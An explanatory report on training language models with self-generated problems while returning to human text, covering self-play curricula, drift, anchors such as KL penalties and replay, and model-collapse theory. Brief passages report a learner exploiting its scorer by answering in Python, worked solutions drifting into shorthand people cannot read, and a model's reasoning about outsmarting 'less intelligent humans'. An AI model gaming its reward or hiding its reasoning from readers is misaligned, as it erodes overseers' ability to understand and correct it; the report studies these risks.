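# Training language models on hard generated problems while returning to human text

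## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Developers increasingly train these models on problems written by the model in training or by another model, and they aim for problems that are hard for the model in training. These problems and their answers need not stay close to human language or to work that people need done. Some researchers therefore propose putting human text back into the training, either alongside the generated problems or at intervals between them. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) comes close to stating this idea. The paper describes a model that plants and repairs its own software bugs, and an appendix advises against using self-generated training to improve a model's natural language unless the training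 stays grounded in the language people currently use.

### How developers train a language model

Training starts with a very large collection of human text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The standard measure of error is the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. The loss is 0.69 when *p* = 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model its vocabulary, its grammar and most of its facts.

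A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers fix this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further in the same way on a smaller set of requests paired with good responses.

Reinforcement learning comes last and works differently, because the model has no right answer to copy. It makes several attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more probable and the failures less so. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses a common version in which each attempt's score counts relative to the average for that problem. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model succeeds in two of eight attempts, the average is 0.25, so each right answer counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every difference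 is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Pretraining penalises departures from human text at every token. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers scores only the final answer, so the text before it can change in any way that keeps the score high.

### Why developers want generated problems, and hard ones

The supply of human material is limited, and a fixed set of problems gets easier as the model improves. Kuba and colleagues point out that the prompts people supply limit a model by their intellectual complexity as well as by their number. Much of a problem set can also go to waste. In 2025, Thomas Foster and colleagues found that on two widely used datasets the model solved many questions on every attempt or on none, throughout training, according to an essay by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners. They proposed favouring questions that the model solves some of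 the time, which is usually what "hard" means in this literature. Developers want problems with a low but nonzero pass rate, which is the share of the model's sampled attempts that the checker marks correct.

RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, from a course on training methods, reports that machine-written examples have already largely replaced human-written ones in fine-tuning, but that evaluation still needs human grounding.

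The writer Gwern argues in the essay *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* that a model can learn from text that a model wrote, because the text can contain the results of computation even when it adds no new information. A strong chess program's games contain nothing that the rules of chess don't already imply, yet a language model that trains on them plays better. Likewise, if a model makes a thousand attempts at a problem and a checker picks out the one that works, the model can learn to produce that answer directly. The gain comes from the search and the checking, so this explanation holds only to the extent that the checker is reliable.

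### From board games to language models

In the usual set-up, a generator writes problems and a learner attempts them. A generated curriculum is the resulting stream of problems, whose difficulty follows the learner's current ability. Often one network does both jobs. Kuba and colleagues prepend a special prompt when their model is to write a task and omit it when the model is to answer one. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) also uses one set of parameters for both roles, and it rewards the generator for problems that are neither trivial nor impossible.

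The proposal is modeled on self-play in board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, with only the rules as input. Its opponent improved as fast as it did, so the games never became too easy. Self-play worked unusually well here because the rules of a board game determine who won and contain everything there is to learn about the game. Go also involves no language, so AlphaZero had no vocabulary to lose during training.

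Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, turned self-play from a contest into a way of setting tasks. They gave one agent two controllers, Alice and Bob. Alice moves around an environment and changes some things, then Bob must undo what Alice did or, in another version, repeat it. Alice's reward rises with the time Bob takes and falls with the time Alice takes, so Alice does best by finding the simplest task that Bob can't yet do. In the repeat version, every task is known to be possible because Alice has already done it, whereas a language model that writes questions may write some that can't be answered.

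In all but the simplest experiment, Sukhbaatar and colleagues mixed self-play episodes with episodes of the target task. They set the share of self-play at 1% in a car-driving task, 10% in a StarCraft task and 20% in a maze, though it made up 75% of the steps in one variant of a swimming task. They also measured what happens when the practice tasks differ from the real one. In the maze, the real task always began with the light off, and the agent had to find the switch. The researchers varied the share of self-play episodes that began in the dark from 10% to 90%. Bob needed markedly fewer real episodes to learn the task when practice resembled it, but the benefit shrank when practice taught an opposite habit, such as turning the light back off. The maze is a toy environment without language, but the experiment is an early measurement of an effect that is important later in this report.

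Researchers applied this idea to language models late. In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy asked in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why one language model couldn't write ever harder problems for another, and said that nobody had done it convincingly. Earlier attempts included Absolute Zero, from May 2025, which trained a single model to write and solve programming tasks, with a program that runs code as the judge. The field has since grown quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) collected 340 papers, 69% of them from 2026, in which a model generates its own training data, rewards or teaching signals, including through self-play.

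### One cycle, with invented numbers

Suppose a developer trains in cycles of 100 updates, an update being one adjustment of the model's parameters. Ninety updates use generated problems and the next ten use human text, here meaning raw documents. (All the figures in this example are made up.)

For each of the ninety updates the generator writes 200 problems, and the learner attempts each of them eight times. A filter, or data gate, discards the problems that have no checkable answer and those that the learner solved every time or never. Say 64 survive. The update then uses the 512 marked attempts on those 64 problems. After ninety rounds of this the developer switches to next-token prediction on the documents for ten updates, and then the cycle starts again. The developer takes measurements at three points:

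| Measurement | Before the cycle | After 90 updates on generated problems | After 10 updates on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen human-written problems solved | 40% | 46% | 45% |
| Loss on unseen human documents | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.12 |
| Worked solutions that human readers can follow | 95% | 80% | 90% |

On these numbers, the generated block taught the learner something useful but damaged its language, and the human block repaired most of the damage but removed one point of the gain. A loss of 2.10 means the model gave the right token a typical probability of about 12.2%. That probability fell to 10.5% after the generated block and rose to 12.0% after the human block.

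The last two rows can change independently, so the example includes both. A model may still predict human prose well while its own worked solutions turn into shorthand that people can't follow. The table leaves out the pass rate on generated problems because the generator keeps adjusting the difficulty, so the rate might stay near 50% all year whether or not the learner improved.

Even this table wouldn't prove that the human text repaired the losses. The developer would need a second run with 100 updates on generated problems and no human text, to see whether the losses kept growing. It would also help to give the ten updates on human text to a copy of the model that had skipped the generated block, since a little extra training on documents might improve any model's scores.

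Similar ratios are used in practice. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) draws 80% of each training round's problems from the newest batch and 20% from a buffer, partly to limit drift between rounds. The buffer stores problems rather than prose, so this replay keeps the learner practising old types of problem but does not directly help maintain its English.

### Two kinds of drift

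"Drift" covers two failures. In language drift, a model loses human vocabulary, grammar or word meaning as it trains for something else. In task drift, the training problems move away from the tasks people care about.

Kuba and colleagues ran into something like the first. In some of their runs, the learner began answering most requests in the programming language Python, even where it clearly didn't help, because the automatic scorer happened to reward it. This is a mild case, since people can at least read Python. It would be worse if a learner fixed real faults in payroll software while its notes shrank to abbreviations that nobody else could decipher. Wei and colleagues compare this to closed teams of human engineers, whose documents fill up with acronyms until outsiders can't follow them.

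Wei and colleagues illustrate task drift with a thought experiment about long multiplication. If the learner finds it difficult, the generator can keep the pass rate wherever its reward is highest just by adding digits, without ever writing another kind of problem. The learner gets a little better at multiplying long numbers and eventually stops improving, while the generator still receives its full reward. The prompts that Kuba and colleagues print from their own run suggest a similar drift. After 500 rounds their generator wrote a sensible question about Montessori classrooms, but after 1,000 it wrote a request for instructions to build a submarine that dives to 100 metres on a single 12-litre scuba tank.

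The submarine request is written in faultless English, so a fluency test would miss that a generator's tasks had drifted badly. Grading only final answers would likewise miss that a learner's working had become unreadable.

### Five kinds of anchor

In this report, an anchor is anything that keeps training close to human language or human tasks. Researchers use at least five, and they don't all constrain the same thing.

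Interleaving alternates blocks of generated problems with blocks of human text, as in the invented cycle. This lets a developer measure the effect of each block separately. But nothing corrects the model during a generated block, so these blocks have to be short enough that the next block of human text can still undo the damage.

Mixing puts both kinds of data into the same batches or the same training set at a fixed ratio, so that the model is pulled toward human data throughout training. Sukhbaatar and colleagues did this with game episodes. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does it with documents. Its model learns how the documents in its pretraining collection relate to one another, uses what it learned to write a large new collection, and trains on the two jointly.

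A generator can also base its problems on human documents. In a system called SPICE, the generator draws each question and its reference answer from a document, while Wei and colleagues' generator plants bugs in real code repositories. This ties the subject matter to things people have made, which mainly guards against task drift, but it doesn't constrain the learner's own wording.

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a frozen copy of itself. If the model in training produces a piece of text with probability *p* and the frozen copy produces it with probability *q*, the penalty is β ln(*p*/*q*), where the developer chooses β. For text that has become ten times as probable, the penalty is about 2.3β. Kuba and colleagues apply it to both roles and credit it with stopping the generator from producing meaningless strings that defeat the learner. Some runs still degenerated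 into nonsense, so the researchers added a second safeguard, a score from the frozen copy for how clear and helpful each exchange was.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses Lean, a program that verifies formal mathematical proofs, to check the model's answers instead of having the model mark its own work. Chen and colleagues rank ways of checking answers, from formal verifiers like Lean down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that self-training does well where answers can be checked and degrades where they can't. A checker guarantees only correctness, so Lean will accept a valid proof even if mathematicians can't read it or have no interest in the theorem. To avoid uninteresting theorems, *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* requires the generator to write simpler problems related to specific target problems that the learner has failed to solve.

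Most studies test only one part of the full proposal. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) sorts several of the best-known systems by what they take from outside the model. R-Zero generates mathematical questions, guided by the learner's own uncertainty. Absolute Zero relies on running code. R-Few uses labelled examples both to guide the generator and to train the learner, while SPICE and DARC work from documents. According to the paper's descriptions, none of these systems alternates its problems with blocks of ordinary human prose.

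The experiments by Wei and colleagues are incomplete in the same way. Their model trained on bugs in real repositories, with software tests as the checker, and its scores on two software repair benchmarks rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points. Those benchmarks describe the bugs in plain English, which the training never did, so the model had evidently kept enough English to read them. But training lasted only 150 updates, and the researchers did not measure how the model's writing changed. No experiment in the paper tests their advice about human language, which rests on argument and on older work with games.

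## The argument for returning to human text, premise by premise

Spelled out in full, the argument for returning to human text needs four premises:

1. The generator's reward contains no term for human language or human needs.
2. Training on the generator's problems changes weights (another word for a model's parameters) that the learner also uses for human language.
3. Training on human text repairs that damage without undoing what the learner gained from the problems.
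4. The human corpus, meaning the body of human text that developers train on, is a fair stand-in for the language and tasks that people want.

If either of the first two premises is false, there is little damage for human text to repair. If the third is false, returning to human text takes away as much as it restores, and if the fourth is false, it moves the model in the wrong direction.

### What the generator's reward contains

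Absolute Zero, a system that writes and solves its own programming tasks, is a clear example of premise 1. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the learner's pass rate *r* on each proposed task from eight attempts. The generator's reward is 1 − *r*, or zero if the learner solved the task every time or never. A task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one solved four times earns 0.5. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the learner can solve at all, although the paper describes tasks of moderate difficulty as the best rewarded. A payroll calculation and a pointless shuffling of digits earn the same reward if the learner solves them equally often.

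Zhao and colleagues penalise bad formatting, but a well-formatted proposal only needs the right tags and a program that runs. Some tasks also include a natural-language message describing the program, and the researchers don't constrain its content.

The forum essay *Self-Play By Analogy* predicts that a model trained on its own output will magnify its small quirks, much as people left alone with a language develop a dialect. People left alone with chess will instead converge on strong play, because chess has clear rules and a winner, while nothing counts as winning at language. This is only an analogy, and it fits best where nothing checks what the model writes.

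The obvious objection is that the generator has already trained on human text and receives its instructions in English, so it tends to propose tasks that a person might propose. Absolute Zero's tasks included string manipulation and finding the area of a triangle by Heron's formula. After the system trained only on its own coding tasks, its average on human-written mathematics benchmarks rose by 10.9 points with a general base model and by 15.2 with one specialised in code. Its curriculum had evidently stayed close to human mathematics.

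But a human starting point helps only while its influence lasts, and these runs were just 500 steps long. A version built on Llama-3.1-8B also wrote in its reasoning about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The text was readable English, but nobody wanted it and the reward did not discourage it.

Developers can also design the system to avoid the problem. When Zhao and colleagues prompted the model to generate problems without training it for that role, the overall score fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. SPICE and R-Few keep a trained generator but give it human material to work from. So premise 1 is true of Absolute Zero, but a developer who doesn't want the consequences can change the reward or remove it.

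### Whether the training damages language

The evidence against premise 2 is stronger. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning causes surprisingly little catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities that often occurs when neural networks train on something new. The researchers trained copies of a language model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning on given answers, and others by reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. Under reinforcement learning, scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely moved as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached the same skill only by losing old ones, most sharply in mathematics.

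They argue that this happens because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own attempts, so it can only strengthen answers the model already gives some of the time. It tends to settle on a solution close to the starting model, even when many others would work. They measured closeness by KL divergence, the average log-ratio between two models' probabilities.

They checked this on a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and handwritten digits. They then trained it to label any even digit with any even digit, and any odd digit with any odd digit, so the task had many correct solutions. The KL divergence on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much clothing recognition the network lost. In the language models the figure was 71%. Supervised training on the set of correct labels closest to the network's original behaviour caused even less forgetting than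 reinforcement learning did. How far training moves a model from its original behaviour therefore seems to matter more than the training method.

*The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports a compatible result from the weights themselves. Each layer of a network amplifies its input more in some directions than in others, and the directions it amplifies most are called the principal directions. Supervised fine-tuning changes the weights along these directions, whereas reinforcement learning on checkable problems mostly avoids them and so preserves the structure learned in pretraining.

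Even so, Shenfeld and colleagues trained on fixed sets of questions. A generator keeps writing new ones, and reinforcement learning keeps the learner close to its most recent version, which may be far from the original after thousands of updates. Under their rule, forgetting should increase with the total distance from the original. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it reports a weaker relationship between KL divergence and lost performance. The correlation is 0.52, so KL divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in lost performance.

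Forgetting also happens in practice. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found that recent vision-language models trained for reasoning had clearly lost general knowledge they had gained in pretraining.

Another gap is that most of the benchmarks in *RL's Razor* are multiple choice, so a model's prose could get worse without lowering its score. In the experiments by Kuba and colleagues, the learner that answered most requests in Python may have kept every fact it knew. On this evidence, premise 2 is weak for a short run of reinforcement learning. It is more plausible for a long run, or for a developer who fine-tunes on another model's solutions.

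### A toy model of repair

Suppose the whole model is one weight, *w*, which starts at 0. Let its loss on human text be *w*²/2, which is lowest at *w* = 0, and its loss on generated problems (the synthetic loss) be (*w* − 1)²/2, which is lowest at *w* = 1. Each training step moves *w* by 0.1 times the slope of the loss:

- a synthetic step replaces *w* with 0.9*w* + 0.1, closing a tenth of the gap to 1
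- a human step replaces *w* with 0.9*w*, closing a tenth of the gap to 0

Now repeat nine synthetic steps and one human step. If *w* is the value just after a human step, nine synthetic steps take it to 1 − 0.9⁹(1 − *w*), or about 0.613 + 0.387*w*. The human step multiplies that by 0.9. The cycle settles where *w* = 0.9(0.613 + 0.387*w*), which gives *w* ≈ 0.85 after the human step and 0.94 before it. Other schedules settle elsewhere:

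| Repeating schedule | Range of *w* | Human loss | Synthetic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic steps only | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 90 synthetic, 10 human | 0.35 to 1.00 | 0.06 to 0.50 | 0.00 to 0.21 |
| 9 synthetic, 1 human | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 0.00 to 0.01 |
| 1 synthetic, 1 human | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.11 to 0.14 |

With one human step in ten, the drift is bounded but large. Even just after the human step, the human loss is 0.36, against 0.50 with no human text. Alternating single steps keeps *w* near the middle. Ryan Lowe and colleagues studied this zig-zag in communication games. Block length also matters. Following 90 generated steps with 10 human steps uses the same share of human text as following nine with one, but lets *w* swing much further.

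In every row, though, a lower loss on human text comes with a higher loss on synthetic data. Training on human text repairs the model only by undoing what it learned from the synthetic data, so with one weight, premise 3 is false under any schedule.

The schedule that achieved little with one weight repairs nearly all the damage when the model has a second weight, *v*. Let the human loss be (*w* + *v*)²/2, leave the synthetic loss as it was, and start both weights at 0. The generated problems still do damage, because pushing *w* to 1 while *v* stays at 0 raises the human loss to 0.5. But both losses are zero at *w* = 1, *v* = −1. A human step lowers both weights by 0.1(*w* + *v*). The next block of synthetic steps brings *w* back toward 1 without changing *v*, so the repair accumulates. After 50 cycles of nine synthetic steps and one human step, *w* is about 0.999, *v* is about −0.992 and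 both losses are below 0.0001.

Premise 3 therefore requires a model with enough capacity to satisfy both losses at once, which large language models may well have. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) concludes that learning a new task need not cause forgetting as long as the training loss includes past data. In a small experiment with a series of tasks, replay eliminated forgetting. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* describes a method that preserved general knowledge and improved reasoning by replaying general data during fine-tuning and adjusting the weight of each objective. Both results come from training on old and new material together, so they show that replay can prevent damage, whereas interleaving has to repair damage that has already happened. Experiments would also have to determine the replay ratio that a real model needs.

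Spare capacity also has a drawback, because it lets the model write clear prose in documents while using private shorthand in its worked solutions. Training on human documents would hardly change the shorthand, since they don't exercise the part of the model that produces it.

### Can generated data contain anything new?

A separate argument for human text comes from information theory. It holds that generated data can't contain more than its source, so a model that trains on its own output can at best stay where it is. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state this in terms of mutual information, *I*(*X*; *Z*), which measures how much knowing *Z* reduces one's uncertainty about *X*. Let *X* be whatever the model should learn about and *Z*ₜ the model after *t* rounds. If the model writes all its own training data and nothing else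 enters, the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, gives

*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ).

The model may keep what it knows about *X* or lose some of it, but it can't learn more about it. Li and colleagues saw such a loss in a model that judged whether responses met a user's requirements. They repeatedly trained the judge on its own verdicts while the responses stayed the same. It accepted fewer responses each round until it rejected nearly all of them, although its individual criticisms looked plausible.

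An outside signal *S*, such as the result of running a program, loosens the limit:

*I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₜ).

The last term is the information the signal provides about *X* beyond what the model already contains. A right-or-wrong verdict provides at most one bit, a maximum it can reach only when the pass rate is 50%. The maximum falls to 0.54 bits when one attempt in eight succeeds, and to zero when the result is certain in advance. Li and colleagues conclude that synthetic data can improve a model only when some such signal is added to the training loop.

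In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* (2025), Gwern replies that the inequality "means much less than meets the eye" because it doesn't account for the computation that learning requires. No real learner can work out everything its data implies, so text that stores the results of computation, such as a chess program's games, can teach it something. Generated text can also store information from selection and checking. A person who picks one sample out of 1,024 adds at most ten bits, and a reader might leave a comment that points out a mistake.

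Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give this reply a mathematical form. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They illustrate it with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed rule. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15 the models soon learned all there was to learn, and under rule 30 they learned nothing. Under rule 54 they kept improving throughout training, because the rule produces patterns that a limited learner can discover. All three rules are about equally short, so the computation itself created something to learn under rule 54 and only noise under rule 30. Rule 30 also shows a risk in writing hard problems, since its outputs are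 extremely hard to predict and the models learned nothing from them.

This answers the information objection for mathematics, code and games, where the rules settle what is true and computation can work out the consequences. It is a much weaker answer for human language, because computing from the rules of Python can't reveal that a word has changed its meaning or that people have begun to want a new kind of help. In Li and colleagues' terms, running code supplies plenty of information when *X* is correct programming but almost none when *X* is current English usage, so the same training loop can be open for code and closed for English. Human text is an obvious source of the missing information. I think this is the best argument for returning to it, because it doesn't depend on how much damage the generated problems do.

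### Whether human text is the right target

Premise 4 faces the objection that relying on human data limits how capable a system can become. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that imitating people can't take a system far beyond what people know, and that a human rater who judges an action before seeing its results will mark down strategies the rater doesn't appreciate. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect a system that learns from experience to find more efficient ones.

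Silver and Sutton argue that an agent that learns to reason from human thought can inherit its errors. Such an agent might have explained a physical problem by spirits 5,000 years ago, and by Newtonian mechanics 300 years ago. People moved beyond each explanation by testing ideas against the world, and Silver and Sutton want AI systems to do the same. Zhao and colleagues add that a system that surpasses human intelligence may have little left to learn from human-designed tasks.

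The objection is serious because next-token training doesn't separate language from content. The loss is just as high for a true statement that the writer didn't believe as for a misspelling. If *w* = 1 in the toy model were a real discovery and *w* = 0 a common mistake, every training step on human text would make the model worse.

The evidence that human data already limits models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues' best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4 on coding and mathematics, against 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-made questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, the model trained on human-made questions scored higher, at 20.5 against 19.2. All these models had also learned from human text in pretraining. Silver and Sutton's own leading example, the theorem prover AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs before it generated a hundred million more.

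Silver and Sutton also give people a role in their proposal. They suggest that a user could set a goal such as getting fitter, and the system could build its reward from measurements such as heart rate, then correct that reward over time based on the user's satisfaction. They concede that moving away from human ways of thinking may make AI systems harder to interpret, which is one of the losses that a return to human text should prevent.

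Premise 4 is stronger for language than for tasks. English is whatever its speakers and writers use, so a large and recent sample of their writing is close to the right standard. But that sample is a poor guide to what people want done, because it contains many arguments and advertisements and far fewer examples of one person helping another with a task such as fixing a spreadsheet. A developer worried about task drift would do better with real requests and good responses to them.

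### Human text compared with a KL penalty

A KL penalty also limits how far the learner moves, and it needs no human text during training. But it pulls the learner toward a frozen copy of the earlier model, including that model's errors. Suppose that in the one-weight model, pretraining left the frozen copy slightly wrong, at *w* = 0.2, and treat the penalty as a pull toward that point. If the penalty and the generated problems pull equally hard, *w* settles at 0.6. With human text in place of the penalty, it settles at 0.5. A stronger penalty can bring *w* back toward 0.2 but never below it, whereas human text can bring it toward 0.

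The usual penalty and replay also act on different text. The penalty applies to what the learner writes while solving generated problems, so if no problem calls for a letter of condolence, the penalty does not directly protect the ability to write one. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a related weakness. When an old behaviour has become rare in the model's own samples, a batch may contain no example of it, and the update then proceeds as if only the new task existed. If the behaviour appears once in a thousand samples, a batch of 512 will contain no example of it about 60% of the time. Replay adds examples to the batch however rare the behaviour has become.

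On the other hand, the penalty does cover the learner's worked solutions, which human documents mostly don't. It discourages each step into shorthand, but it also discourages useful new ways of reasoning. A copy frozen before training also can't protect skills that the learner has gained since. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) instead replays the learner's own earlier successes, which gave higher final rewards than training without replay in all six mathematics and coding settings the paper plots.

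Replay can use text sampled from the old model instead of human text. *Forgetting in Language Models* froze a copy of the model before each new task, sampled text from it and trained on the samples. On average, this has the same effect as a KL penalty that covers everything the old model would write. It worked well enough that a developer who only wants to preserve a model's language may not need human text. But human text can also correct the old model's mistakes and keep it up to date, which the model's own samples can't do.

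Developers can also combine replay with a KL penalty. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) added both to supervised fine-tuning of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. With β = 0.01, the models forgot almost nothing but learned the new material slightly less well. With β = 0.001, they learned it as well as under ordinary fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much on average.

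### Measurements that would test each premise

Benchmark scores alone can't settle any of the four premises. More direct tests are possible:

| Premise | Measurement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reward ignores human language and needs | Train one generator on pass rates and only prompt another; have people rate problems from each stage without knowing the source | Ratings of the trained generator's problems hold steady over a long run |
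| 2. Training damages language | Before and after a long run on generated problems alone, record the loss on unseen human documents and have people rate the learner's prose and working | Neither changes by more than the usual difference between runs |
| 3. Human text repairs without undoing | Copy a damaged model; give one copy human text, another more generated problems and a third samples from the original model | Every gain in language costs a matching share of the newly solved problems |
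| 4. The corpus is a fair stand-in | Anchor one model with general documents and another with recent requests and good responses; let users compare them on their own work | The first model predicts human documents better, but users prefer the second |

The test of premise 3 is worth repeating at several model sizes. If repair depends on having enough capacity to satisfy both losses, a larger model should lose less of what it learned from the generated problems for the same recovery in language. If the trade-off stays the same as models grow, the two goals probably conflict inherently, as they do in the one-weight model, and more human text will only shift the balance between them.

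## Theory and simulation of models trained on their own output

According to the information argument in the previous section, a model that trains only on its own output can keep what it knows or lose it, but can't add to it. Research on model collapse is about how fast such a model loses knowledge and what prevents the loss. Most of it consists of simulations with small language models and theorems about simple statistical models. Each model usually trains on random samples from the previous one, but a generator of hard problems selects what it writes, so the results don't carry over directly.

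*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which the output of each generation of models pollutes the next generation's training data. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

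Other researchers use the term "model collapse" differently, which explains some of their disagreements. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues use it to mean that error keeps growing from one generation to the next. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2025), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that adding data stops reducing the error. A model can avoid the first kind of collapse and still show the second.

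### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

One simple model consists of two numbers, the mean and the variance of a normal distribution, with the variance starting at 1. In each generation, we draw *n* samples from the current model and compute their mean and their average squared distance from that mean. These become the mean and variance of the next model, and we discard the samples.

Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the variance computed from *n* samples is, on average, 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance. After *t* generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵗ times the original. With *n* = 100, about 37% is left after 100 generations.

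Statisticians usually correct this bias by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which keeps the expected variance at 1 in every generation. But Shumailov and colleagues prove that the model still collapses. The variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The average variance stays at 1 only because the variance becomes very large in a few runs. In a typical run with *n* = 100, about 36% of the variance remains after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13% without it.

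The underlying cause is sampling noise. Each generation learns the previous one's errors as if they were real data, and a narrow set of samples contains no evidence that the original distribution was wider.

Larger samples slow collapse. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) show in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the number of generations until collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, *n*. They conclude that collapse could be very slow in practice if training extracts nearly all the information in the samples. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a less reassuring bound for complicated models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected distance from the original after *t* generations is at least 1 − exp(−*t*²*d*/(128π*n*)), where *d* is the effective number of dimensions. If a model has as many effective dimensions as samples, the distance is at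 least 0.63 after 20 generations.

Suresh and colleagues also study word frequencies, which are closer to language drift. Their model counts how often each word occurs, samples a new corpus from those frequencies and repeats. A word missing from one corpus can never return. A word that occurred ten times in the original has about a 10% to 26% chance of surviving 100 generations, while a word that occurred 1,000 times is almost certain to survive. Rare words therefore disappear long before average scores change much.

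### Language models that learn from their predecessors

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia text, had it continue passages from that text, and trained the next generation on the continuations. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

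Fine-tuning on the original text lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity then rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations trained only on generated text. The degradation was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text. In one example, the ninth-generation model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

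This experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the 10% of original text, because the runs that included it trained for ten passes over the data and the runs without it for five. The researchers also generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it favours common wording from the start. When they penalised repetition, perplexity doubled compared with the original, so repeated phrases weren't the only problem.

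### What changes when the original data stay

Keeping the original samples changes the result for the bell curve completely. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, let the data accumulate, so that each generation fits its mean and variance to all samples so far, original and generated. In generation *k*, the expected variance now shrinks only by the factor 1 − 1/(*nk*²). These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product levels off at

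sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*),

which is about 98% for *n* = 100. The original samples make up an ever smaller share of the data, but the first few models stay close to them and most later samples stay close to those models.

A developer could instead keep the training set at a fixed size and include some fresh samples from the original distribution each time. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses this set-up for image-type generators. For the bell curve, a short calculation gives the expected variance in the long run:

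| Training set for each new model | Long-run expected variance |
|---|---|
| 100 samples from the last model | 0% |
| 99 from the last model, 1 from the original distribution | 66% |
| 90 from the last model, 10 from the original distribution | 95% |
| All samples so far, original and generated | 98% |

Keeping 1% of the data real is enough to prevent complete collapse, and *The Deterministic Horizon* likewise concludes that even this much makes a difference. The number of real samples matters more here than their share. If each generation has 10,000 samples and 1% are real, the variance settles at 99.5% of its original value.

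Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. The first model learns its weights from *n* real examples whose answers contain random noise of variance σ². Each later model learns from answers that its predecessor produced, with new noise added. The first model's expected error is *E*₁ = σ²*d*/(*n* − *d* − 1). After *g* generations the error is

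- *gE*₁ if each new dataset replaces the last
- (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*g*²)*E*₁ if the datasets accumulate

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645. It stays bounded because the newest batch makes up only 1/*g* of the data, so its noise contributes 1/*g*² to the squared error.

If *E*₁ is 0.1, the error after 100 generations is 10 under replacement and about 0.16 under accumulation. Accumulation also increases the amount of data, but that alone doesn't explain the lower error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. Its error grows with the logarithm of *g*, without an upper limit, and reaches about 0.52 after 100 generations.

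Accumulation limits the damage, but in this setting adding generated data never gives a better model than training on the original examples alone. After 99 rounds of generated data, the error is 63% higher than that of the first model, which was trained only on real examples. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the same bound to a much wider family of statistical models.

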